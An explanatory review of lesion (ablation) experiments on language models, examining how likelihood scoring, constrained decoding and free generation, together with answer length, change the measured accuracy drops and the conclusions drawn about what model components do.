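# Scoring lesion experiments on language models: answer length, answer format and likelihood scoring

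## What a lesion experiment measures and how its answers are scored

A lesion experiment on a language model disables one part of a trained network, without retraining the rest, and measures how far the network's test score falls. The name comes from neurology, where doctors compare the site of a patient's brain damage with the abilities the patient has lost. Researchers also call the method ablation, or pruning when the part is removed permanently. They use lesions to work out which parts of a model store facts, handle grammar or carry out arithmetic. Engineers use them to find parts they could remove to make a model smaller and cheaper. Both groups compare the model's accuracy with and without the part, and that accuracy depends on the scoring method, the rule that turns a model's outputs or probabilities into right and wrong answers. A different rule can change how far accuracy falls,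 and sometimes which parts lower it when disabled.

### How the model produces text

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward component transforms the result, and both add their output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

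$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward component adds. The attention component consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each contribute separately to the sum. Neurons, or units, are smaller still: single numbers inside these vectors. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model common in lesion studies, has 16 layers with 32 heads in each.

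After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program running the model takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 runs of the model, and an error at token 30 becomes part of the input for every later token.

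### Making the lesion

The simplest lesion, zero ablation, sets a unit's output to zero for every input. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which keeps the unit at an ordinary level but removes any information about the current text. Resampling substitutes the value the unit took on an unrelated input. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared the three methods on Mistral 7B in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. The intact model predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of its attention neurons disabled at random, accuracy was 49.7% under mean ablation, 48.0% under zero ablation, and between 18% and 27% under resampling, depending on where the substitute values came from.

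Other lesions are coarser, such as removing a whole layer. The experimenter passes the vector that would have entered the layer straight to the next one, as *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) describes. This works because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half of its layers before its performance collapsed. A lesion can also be partial. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes setting a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a component's weights to zero, which gives a scale of severity.

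Pochinkov and his co-authors expect a lesion to harm a model in two ways. It removes the information that the lesioned part was computing, and it pushes the rest of the network into states that did not occur in training. Only the first kind of harm is evidence of the part's function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to studies that claim to have found a "language network" inside a model by zeroing units. It argues that these units may be outliers with abnormal activations, so that zeroing them would disrupt the model whatever their function.

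The usual precaution is a random-lesion control, a set of lesions of the same size at random places, scored the same way. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon cut accuracy on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. General damage does not easily explain that gap, but a random sample will contain few outliers, so the control does not fully answer the objection about outliers.

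### From a fall in accuracy to a claim about function

The inference in a lesion experiment is that if disabling part X lowers accuracy on task Y, then X does Y. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) builds this inference into its definition of a unit's importance for a task, which is the change in accuracy when the unit's output is set to zero. A negative change means that the unit contributes to the task. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed attention heads one at a time from one late layer of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on school mathematics problems collapsed for a few of the heads, which they named "reasoning heads". *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* likewise assigns stored knowledge to the shallow layers and mathematical reasoning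 to the deep ones.

*Llama SLayer 8B* reports that after layers were deleted or inserted, the model's accuracy was zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper took this to mean that the model had lost its "logic inference ability", and used multiple-choice tests for the rest of its measurements. But a score of zero doesn't establish this on its own. A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right on a four-option test, while one that has to write out its answers can know a good deal and score zero, because a written answer counts only if several other things also work.

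The model has to follow the instructions, including any about format. It has to generate text without degeneration (looping, repetition or loss of coherence). Many tests ask for a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer, which has to stay coherent until the problem is solved. The answer must then appear in the place and form that the scoring program requires. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, told commercial models to put a single digit inside an answer tag and marked any output that broke the format as wrong. They also point out that a rigid extraction rule may miss a correct choice wrapped in a sentence such as "The correct answer is (c)". An intact model usually meets all these requirements. A lesion can make it fail any of them, and measured accuracy then falls just as it would if the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic.

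### Four ways to score an answer

The same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings agree are themselves language models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem, and every scoring method is a way around it.

Likelihood scoring avoids the difficulty by generating nothing. The experimenter supplies a fixed set of candidate answers and compares the probabilities that the model gives them. For a question $x$ and a candidate $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the score is the summed log-probability

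$$\ell(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

and the candidate with the highest score is the model's answer. In practice the program joins question and candidate into one text, runs the model over it once, and reads off the probability of each candidate token given everything before it. This is teacher forcing. The preceding tokens always come from the fixed text, so the model never continues from its own mistakes.

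Since every extra token adds another negative number, the plain sum tends to favour short candidates. The length-normalised form divides by the number of tokens:

$$\ell_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\,\ell(y \mid x)$$

Summing the log probabilities of an answer's tokens can favor a different candidate than averaging them. For example, a two-token candidate with probability 0.3 per token has a sum of −2.41, which is higher than the −2.77 of a four-token candidate with probability 0.5 per token. The averages are −1.20 and −0.69, so the longer candidate scores higher by that measure. Other length corrections exist, each with its own side effects.

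The two main versions of likelihood scoring differ in what the candidates are. In letter scoring, the prompt lists labeled options and the candidates are the labels A, B, C and D, so the model has to both find the right option and connect it to its letter. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the multiple-choice formulation. In continuation scoring, which the same paper calls the "cloze formulation", the candidates are the full answer texts. The prompt contains only the question, so the model needs no labels but can't compare the options. A drawback of continuation scoring, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), is that a text may score well because it is common English rather than because it answers the question.

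The remaining two methods let the model write. Constrained decoding forbids every token that would break a required format, such as "a whole number and nothing else", at each step, and the model chooses from the rest. In free generation, the model writes without this restriction until it stops or reaches a length limit, and a program or a judge then extracts the answer.

Likelihood methods appeal to experimenters because they take less compute. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) report that multiple choice needs one run of the model per candidate answer, while generated text needs one run per token. They cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average by recasting generation tests in forms that need less compute. A lesion study repeats its test for every lesion, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* covers 2,528 lesions.

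### One question, four verdicts

Suppose a model is asked, "A tray holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. Mia uses 5 eggs. How many eggs are left?" The answer is 19. The intact model answers correctly under all four methods. The same model with a lesion gives the probabilities below, which are invented for illustration. Each candidate text is two tokens long, a number and the word "eggs".

| Candidate | Probability of its letter | Summed log-probability of its text | Per token |
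|---|---|---|---|
| A. 15 eggs | 0.34 | −2.63 | −1.32 |
| B. 19 eggs | 0.27 | −1.71 | −0.86 |
| C. 24 eggs | 0.12 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| D. 29 eggs | 0.05 | −4.02 | −2.01 |

Letter scoring marks the damaged model wrong because the model gives A a higher probability than B, the correct option. The lesion may have weakened the link between each option and its label, leaving a bias towards whichever letter comes first. Continuation scoring marks the model right because "19 eggs" is the most probable of the four texts, with or without length normalisation.

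For constrained decoding, the prompt again contains only the question, and the format allows only digits. The most probable first token is "The", at 0.30, but the constraint rules it out. The most probable remaining token is "19", at 0.20, so the model answers correctly. If the prompt had included the labelled list and the format had required a letter, greedy constrained decoding would have returned A, as letter scoring did.

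For free generation, the prompt asks for step-by-step working and a last line beginning "The answer is". The damaged model writes that 4 rows of 6 is 24, that 24 minus 5 is 19 eggs, and then repeats the word "eggs" up to the length limit. The extraction program searches for a number after "The answer is", doesn't find the phrase, and marks the response wrong. A laxer program that took the last number in the text would have extracted 19 and marked the response correct.

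With letter scoring alone, this question would count as evidence that the lesioned part does arithmetic, but with continuation scoring it would count as evidence against that. Song and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in real models, where the layers that seemed to matter under likelihood scoring differed from those that seemed to matter under generation.

### Ability and the auxiliary demands of a test

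Developmental psychologists have long had to consider that children may fail a task because they misunderstood the question or could not hold back a response. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. They argue that performance depends on both the underlying knowledge and the capacity to interpret and carry out the particular test. An auxiliary task demand is a feature of the test that creates difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. In their example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder as arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes the auxiliary demands and can leave the arithmetic unchanged.

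Writing an answer is more demanding than choosing one, even though both draw on the same probabilities. In a forced choice, the right answer only has to be more probable than the other listed options, but in open writing it competes with the whole vocabulary at every step, which is how "The" came out more probable than "19" in the egg example. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that the more demanding version of a test generally gave lower scores, with a wider gap for smaller models. The interaction with size was statistically significant in three of their four domains, but not for a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one 7-billion-parameter model they tracked during training, abilities also appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

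All of those models were intact. A lesioned model seems likely to behave like a weaker one, with the same demands reducing its performance more, but that is an extrapolation. A lesion could just as well damage one narrow ability without affecting the model's writing. Hu and Frank acknowledge that the answer options in forced choice can also introduce artefacts. They cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options had been designed to mislead.

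What counts as auxiliary also depends on the claim. Sustaining 200 tokens of working is auxiliary if the claim is that a head stores multiplication facts, but if the claim is that the head supports multi-step reasoning in text, the working is arguably the ability itself, and a method that skips it doesn't test the claim. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) zeroed 1% of a model's units at a time. The earlier study they built on had used likelihood scoring, but they switched to generated answers to test whether the model could understand the prompt and select correctly among the options. Their accuracy figures therefore also depend on whether the model can read the instruction, so a fall could mean that the lesioned model had lost mathematical or social reasoning, or that it no longer followed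 the prompt.

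## The same lesion under likelihood scoring and under generation

Song and colleagues tested how much the scoring method matters by keeping the lesion and the questions the same and comparing letter scoring, continuation scoring and free generation. They removed one layer at a time from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and ran each damaged model on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

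Under both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was missing. Under generation, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops. Someone using only letter scoring would have concluded that most of the network hardly matters for exam questions. Song and colleagues trust the generation result more. They argue that likelihood scoring understates how fragile a damaged model is, because multi-step reasoning and consistency over a long text need the network's full depth.

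Their mathematics tests show a similar gap. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test that they scored by likelihood, removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points. On the GSM8K school problems, where the same model had to write out its working, removing one of the worst layers lowered accuracy by 60 points or more. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with scoring, since the problems differ and a model that starts only a little above chance has little accuracy to lose. The layers whose removal did harm included 6, 23 and 35 in Qwen3-8B, but were mostly shallow and middle layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's general conclusion that reasoning relies on deep layers therefore fits Qwen better than Llama.

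### How long the generated answers were

Song and colleagues describe their generation method as open-ended writing that continues until the final answer, but they don't report the MMLU prompt or the length of the outputs. They cite an evaluation program from EleutherAI. Its documentation page for the test, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, lists variants for letter scoring and continuation scoring, and a generation variant that asks the model to write the correct letter. These closely match the paper's three methods, so the models may only have had to write a letter.

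If so, the explanation about long texts can't be right for MMLU. A model that only has to write "B" doesn't need to stay consistent over many sentences. The letter must still score higher than every other token in the vocabulary and appear where the extraction program looks for it. If the models reasoned in writing first, errors could also have built up over the answer. The published curves are compatible with either explanation.

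### The "reasoning heads" of Qwen3-8B

The heads that Song and colleagues named "reasoning heads" are in layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Removing one of them lowered accuracy on written GSM8K answers by about 0.6, while most of the layer's 32 heads had little or no effect when removed. Qwen3-8B's heads are in groups whose members share some computation, and heads in the same group caused similar drops when removed. Song and colleagues conclude that these few heads dominate multi-step reasoning in the final layer.

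The harmless heads are a rough control, since they show that removing a head from this layer doesn't by itself ruin performance. But the paper has no random-lesion controls, and it doesn't report a readable-answer rate, the share of outputs from which the scorer could extract any answer, right or wrong. It also omits the extraction rule and the length of the outputs. A drop of 0.6 could mean that the model made more mistakes in its working, fell into a loop, or stopped writing its answer in the expected form.

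The position of these heads makes the last two possibilities hard to dismiss. A head in the final layer adds to the vector that the model converts into scores for the next token. No later layer uses its output, so the head can affect the text only by changing which token comes next. It might raise the score of the correct number in a sum, the phrase that introduces the final answer, or the token that ends the text. Scoring the same lesions by likelihood would have helped to distinguish these effects, but Song and colleagues measured the heads only under generation.

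They found much weaker effects in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Lesioning the most important heads lowered accuracy by about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30. The last drop is about ten of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, and picking the worst of many heads could easily produce a drop of that size by chance. They nonetheless describe this model, too, as relying heavily on a small number of specialised heads.

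### Eight components removed from Mistral

He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a sharper contrast in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They removed either eight attention components or eight feed-forward components (MLP layers) from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They picked the components that seemed least important when the model processed a sample of web text, so neither lesion targeted a particular ability. They scored the multiple-choice tests by likelihood and had the model generate its answers on the other tests.

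Raw scores from these two kinds of test aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns points only on the multiple-choice tests. A fairer measure is the share of the above-chance score that survives:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{lesion}} - g}{s_{\text{intact}} - g}$$

where $s$ is the accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Without the eight feed-forward components, Mistral's MMLU score went from 62.1 to 59.1. That gives $R = (59.1 - 25)/(62.1 - 25) = 34.1/37.1$, or about 92%. The table applies the same calculation to other scores from the paper, with the surviving share in brackets.

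| Test | Chance | Intact | Without 8 attention components | Without 8 feed-forward components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood scoring** | | | | |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 62.1 | 62.0 (100%) | 59.1 (92%) |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 47.0 | 46.8 (99%) | 41.2 (74%) |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 78.8 | 80.0 (104%) | 71.1 (73%) |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 50 | 85.9 | 86.0 (100%) | 78.2 (79%) |
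| **Generation** | | | | |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 48.4 | 36.2 (75%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 0 | 27.9 | 20.9 (75%) | 2.0 (7%) |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0 | 13.8 | 0.4 (3%) | 0.0 (0%) |

Correcting for chance makes some of the likelihood results look much worse. On WinoGrande, the model without the feed-forward components kept 90% of its raw score but only 73% of its above-chance score. The true figure for BoolQ may be lower than 79%, because a model can beat 50% on a yes/no test by always giving the more common answer. MMLU, the test that researchers quote most often, is one of the least affected. Even so, the model did not lose much more than a quarter of its above-chance score on any likelihood test in the table, while it lost all of it on GSM8K.

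Removing the attention components took out about 0.3 billion of the model's 7.1 billion parameters, and removing the feed-forward components took out 1.4 billion. Size alone does not explain the feed-forward lesion's greater harm, though, because which lesion does more harm depends on the task. He and colleagues also applied both lesions to E5-Mistral, a version of the model for document search that represents each text as a vector and compares the vectors. Its average score fell from 58.9 to 53.4 without the attention components, but only to 56.8 without the feed-forward components.

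### From a small internal change to a different next token

He and colleagues explain the contrast by tracing the damage through the last steps of the computation. They measured this mainly in another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When they removed a single component, the vector inside the model usually kept almost the same direction, as did the list of raw token scores computed from it, but the probabilities changed much more.

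Let $z_i$ be the raw score of token $i$ in the intact model and $\Delta z_i$ the change that the lesion makes to it. The intact model's probabilities are $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high. Substituting $z_i + \Delta z_i$ for $z_i$ gives the probabilities of the damaged model:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\Delta z_i/T}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j/T}}$$

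The distance between the two sets of probabilities can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Its definition is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. Putting in the expression for $q_i$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\Delta z/T}\right] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z]}{T}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the intact model. If the changes are small, a series expansion turns the first term into $\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z]/T + \mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)/(2T^2)$. The averages cancel, leaving

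$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

The variance measures how unevenly the lesion changes the scores. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only uneven changes affect them, and changes to tokens that were already probable count most. He and colleagues found that the formula closely followed the measured divergences across Qwen's attention layers.

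A small change in the scores can alter the output. Suppose the intact model gives "19" a score of 20 and "15" a score of 19. At $T = 1$, and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. A lesion then lowers the first score by one and raises the second by one. The score vectors (20, 19) and (19, 20) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the probabilities have swapped and the model now writes "15". The exact divergence is 0.46, and the formula gives 0.39.

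The example also shows a weakness in the paper's claim that softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, amplifies the damage. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so under greedy decoding the damaged model would write "15" whether the program chose the token using the scores or the probabilities. The error was already in the scores, and cosine similarity was too coarse a measure to detect it. Softmax matters more when the program samples tokens at random, because the size of each probability then affects the result.

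### Why the ranking of the options can survive

Letter scoring ignores nearly all of this change, because it compares only four tokens. Dividing the damaged model's probability for A by its probability for B removes the sum that they share:

$$\log\frac{q_A}{q_B} = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} + \frac{\Delta z_A - \Delta z_B}{T}$$

If A scored higher than B before the lesion, it still does unless the lesion lowers A's score relative to B's by more than the original gap. Changes to the scores of other tokens, such as "The" or a line break, don't affect the ranking. If the lesion lowers all four letters' scores by the same amount, their order stays the same, even though the model may now be very unlikely to write any of them.

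He and colleagues checked this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after removing eight attention components. The probabilities of the top-ranked tokens changed greatly, but the log-probabilities of the option letters kept a similar pattern, and often the same letter came first. In most cases these letters were far down in the tail of the distribution, where the probabilities changed much less.

The wording of the prompts probably explains why the letters of a multiple-choice question are improbable. The examples in the paper end with a list such as "A) 6 B) 7 C) 8 D) 9", with no "Answer:" after it, so the natural way to continue is to start a sentence or a new line. The usual MMLU prompt ends with "Answer:", which makes a letter a much more likely next token. The observation about the tail may therefore not apply to MMLU scores like those in the table. The argument about ranking doesn't depend on that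 observation, since the equation holds for probable and improbable tokens alike. But the ranking may still change, depending on how evenly a particular lesion changes the four scores.

### Why the divergence grows during writing

Multiple-choice scoring also tests the damaged model at the point most favourable to it, the first generated token, when it and the intact model have read exactly the same prompt. He and colleagues compared the two models' outputs step by step and found them much more alike at this point than later. According to their conference slides, the similarity of the probabilities then drops sharply, and the divergence stays high over most of the remaining steps.

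The paper traces the later divergence to three sources. First, the lesion disturbs the processing of the current token. Second, it has disturbed what the model computed from the prompt, which attention keeps using at every step, though this error stays fixed once the model has read the prompt. Third, the damaged model is continuing text it has written itself. Once it picks a different token from the intact model, it is continuing a different text, and the next choice may take it further away. Teacher forcing removes this third source.

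The measurement of this growth is less conclusive than the theory. He and colleagues used only one word problem, about a girl selling clips to her friends. Also, once two models are writing different texts, their next-token probabilities will differ at a given position even if both texts are correct. "She sold 72" and "The total is 72" would diverge at the first word. In the paper, the divergence for a model compressed by storing its weights at lower precision rose sharply at one point, mainly because the model had already answered the question and was adding redundant text. A high divergence therefore shows that the damaged model is writing something different, but someone has to read the text to tell whether it is worse.

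### Two readings of the gap

The gap between likelihood and generation scores has two possible interpretations. One is that likelihood scoring hides real damage. The layers contribute to the ability, but choosing among a few given answers is so easy that a badly damaged model can still do it. Song and colleagues read their results this way, and He and colleagues likewise warn against taking multiple-choice scores as a sign that a model can still write. The other is that generation adds auxiliary demands, which the damaged model fails to meet even though it can still do the arithmetic or recall the fact.

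Mistral's scores alone can't settle the matter, because MMLU and GSM8K differ in task as well as scoring. The missing feed-forward components may have done arithmetic and had little to do with exam knowledge, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same lesion cut the score on NQ-Open, which asks for facts in answers of only a few words, from 27.9 to 2.0. Since mathematics, programming and factual recall all collapsed, a failure in something they share, such as writing an answer at all, seems more plausible than the loss of three separate abilities. The lesion may still have made facts harder to recall, with the options in MMLU serving as reminders.

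The sample outputs in the paper suggest how a score of zero can arise. Asked about the clips, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still gave the correct total of 72 without four attention or four feed-forward components. Without eight attention components, it began to set up the problem and then produced a string of digits and stray symbols. Without eight feed-forward components, it repeated "and your" over and over. Neither output shows whether the model could still add 48 and 24. He and colleagues don't report how many of Mistral's GSM8K answers were readable, so Mistral's zero in the table may or may not have the same cause.

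Song and colleagues use MMLU throughout, so the task stays the same. But switching from likelihood scoring to generation adds all the demands of writing an answer at once, including format and perhaps length. The experiment therefore shows that the scoring method affects which layers seem important, but not which of these demands is responsible.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, come closer to isolating one of them. They set half of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero, spread across the network, and asked it questions in nine languages about passages supplied with the questions. Each question appeared in three formats, and written answers were limited to 32 tokens. They measured each drop relative to the accuracy that could be lost in that format. The relative drop was 0.21 when the model wrote an answer without seeing any options, 0.10 when it wrote an answer after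 seeing four options, and 0.05 when they scored the options by likelihood. The gap therefore appears even when the questions are the same and the answers are short.

Many of the lost answers were near misses. When the damaged model could no longer write the correct answer but still chose it from the options, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the difference between the intact and damaged models from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points in Swahili, and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. This favours the second interpretation, at least for the ability to find an answer in a passage. Some of the lost answers may not have been wrong. The paper's main example is a question about when the Azores were discovered. The intact model answered "Around 1427". The damaged model answered "the 15th century", which is less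 precise but consistent with that date, and the scorer marked it as an error.

The likelihood scores in this experiment may be too high, though. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so most of them probably didn't appear in the passage, and a model could often have picked the right option just because its words were there. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with wrong options spelled more like the right one, and the results barely changed, but these options also came from other questions. The pattern was different in the smaller Qwen3 models, where the lesion hurt multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as written answers, which looks more like a real loss of the ability.

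Other evidence suggests that broken output doesn't explain every drop in score. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain single layers sharply lowered scores in mathematics and programming while summaries of news articles stayed largely stable, so those models could still write. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) counted correct answers separately from answers that ended normally instead of running into the length limit. With 30% of its layers removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B finished about 7% of its 61,440 answers to competition mathematics problems. With 50% removed, it finished about 45% of them but did worse at mathematics, with only two correct answers. Lack of space therefore wasn't the only problem, although an answer that ends normally can still be nonsense.

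Which interpretation matters more depends on the purpose of the experiment. An engineer who wants a smaller model for a chat service needs to know whether it can write correct answers, so Mistral's zero on GSM8K is decisive whatever its cause. A researcher who claims that a particular head does reasoning has to show that the model fails at reasoning while it can still write answers that the scorer can parse. Asking for a sum whose result is a single token reduces how much the model has to write without supplying the answer. Song and colleagues didn't run such a test on their "reasoning heads", so their results don't show whether a model without one of those heads can still add.

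## How much of a drop answer length can produce

If a lesion makes every token slightly less reliable, accuracy on one-letter answers will barely drop, but a solution of several hundred tokens may fail more often than not. This could produce results like Mistral's, where scores on written mathematics collapsed while scores on exam questions graded by likelihood barely changed.

### The compounding formula

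Let $A_{\text{intact}}$ be the intact model's accuracy on a written test. Suppose the lesion gives every token an extra chance $e$ of a fatal error, meaning a mistake from which the answer never recovers, and that these chances are independent of one another. A single token avoids the extra error with probability $1-e$, and an answer of $L$ tokens avoids it throughout with probability $(1-e)^L$. The damaged model's accuracy is then

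$$A_{\text{lesion}} = A_{\text{intact}}\,(1-e)^L \approx A_{\text{intact}}\,\exp(-eL)$$

The table gives the factor $(1-e)^L$ for three error rates.

| Extra fatal errors per token | 1 token | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.13 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At an error rate of 0.001 per token, one-token answers lose almost no accuracy, typical worked solutions lose about a fifth, and 8,000-token answers are almost never correct. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, can exceed 8,000 tokens on hard problems.

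Solving for $e$ gives the error rate that would explain an observed drop:

$$e = 1 - \left(\frac{A_{\text{lesion}}}{A_{\text{intact}}}\right)^{1/L}$$

Removing eight attention components lowered Mistral's accuracy on the GSM8K school math problems from 48.4% to 36.2%. Assuming its answers averaged 100 tokens, an extra fatal error in about every 345 tokens, a rate of 0.29%, would be enough to produce that drop. Someone reading a few of the answers could easily miss damage that slight.

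The calculation gives a per-token error rate for any drop, so it shows only that length could be responsible. NQ-Open, where answers are only a few words long, provides a rough check. The same lesion also lowered Mistral's score there by a quarter. At an error rate of 0.29% per token, five-token answers should have kept more than 98% of their accuracy. Losing a quarter over five tokens would require a rate of 5.6%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain both scores, and either this lesion also made facts harder to recall or the error rate depends heavily on the task.

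### Sharp drops from gradual damage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, first argued that exact-match scoring of long answers makes smooth change look sudden. They were explaining reports of "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets all $L$ tokens right with probability of about $p^L$. As $p$ improves steadily with model size, $p^L$ stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. This approximation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is false, but they found that it reproduces the reported pattern.

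"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested the effect of answer length on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target answer grew from one to five tokens. The paper then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer. This distance is approximately $L(1-p)$, where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens and $p$ is the probability of getting each token right. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

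If a lesion is made more severe in three stages, with the per-token error rate $e$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.001 and then to 0.01, accuracy on a test with 200-token answers falls to 98%, 82% and then 13% of its original value. On a plot, the model seems to have crossed a threshold, although the error rate rose tenfold from each stage to the next.

Letter scoring can also produce jumps, because a question scores zero until the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. Small test sets add to the problem by hiding low accuracy. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, models that had seemed unable to do the task turned out to have low but above-chance accuracy.

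Partial credit shows gradual damage, but it can also reward useless answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487. The correct answer is 9724, so the output is off by 7,000 but only one edit away. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. In a lesion study, partial credit is best reported alongside accuracy, as a sign of whether the damage was gradual.

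### Where the formula fails

*CRISP* (2026), which describes a method for training reasoning models to write less, uses the independence argument to explain why shorter chains of thought could be more accurate. It assumes one error per 10,000 tokens. At that rate, shortening Qwen3-14B's chains from about 4,139 tokens to 44% of that length should raise accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by a relative 23% to 26%. The paper presents this as a lower bound.

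The paper's own results don't fit its formula. At the assumed error rate, a chain of 4,139 tokens would be error-free only 66% of the time, but Qwen3-14B already scored 93.0% with chains of that length. After training shortened its chains, it scored 96.3%, a relative gain of 3.5%, which implies about 1.5 errors per 100,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B's chains became 57% shorter while its accuracy stayed at 95.7%. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the same model's chains became 28% shorter and its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 58.8%. This is an imperfect test of the formula because the training changed more than chain length. Still, the removed tokens seem to have been mostly harmless on one test and useful on the other, and a single error rate can't represent both.

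Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the formula directly. They argue that few tokens are decisive, and replace the single rate with two:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the answer and $k$ is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, whose correctness depends on distant context. The remaining tokens follow from grammar and what the text has already established, so their error rate $e_{\text{non}}$ is close to zero. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that key tokens make up about 9% of natural text, and they suggest that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, accuracy declines as a power of length instead of exponentially. If $k$ stops growing, accuracy stops declining. They describe their model as a synthesis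 of other people's findings, and nobody has measured its quantities together on one test.

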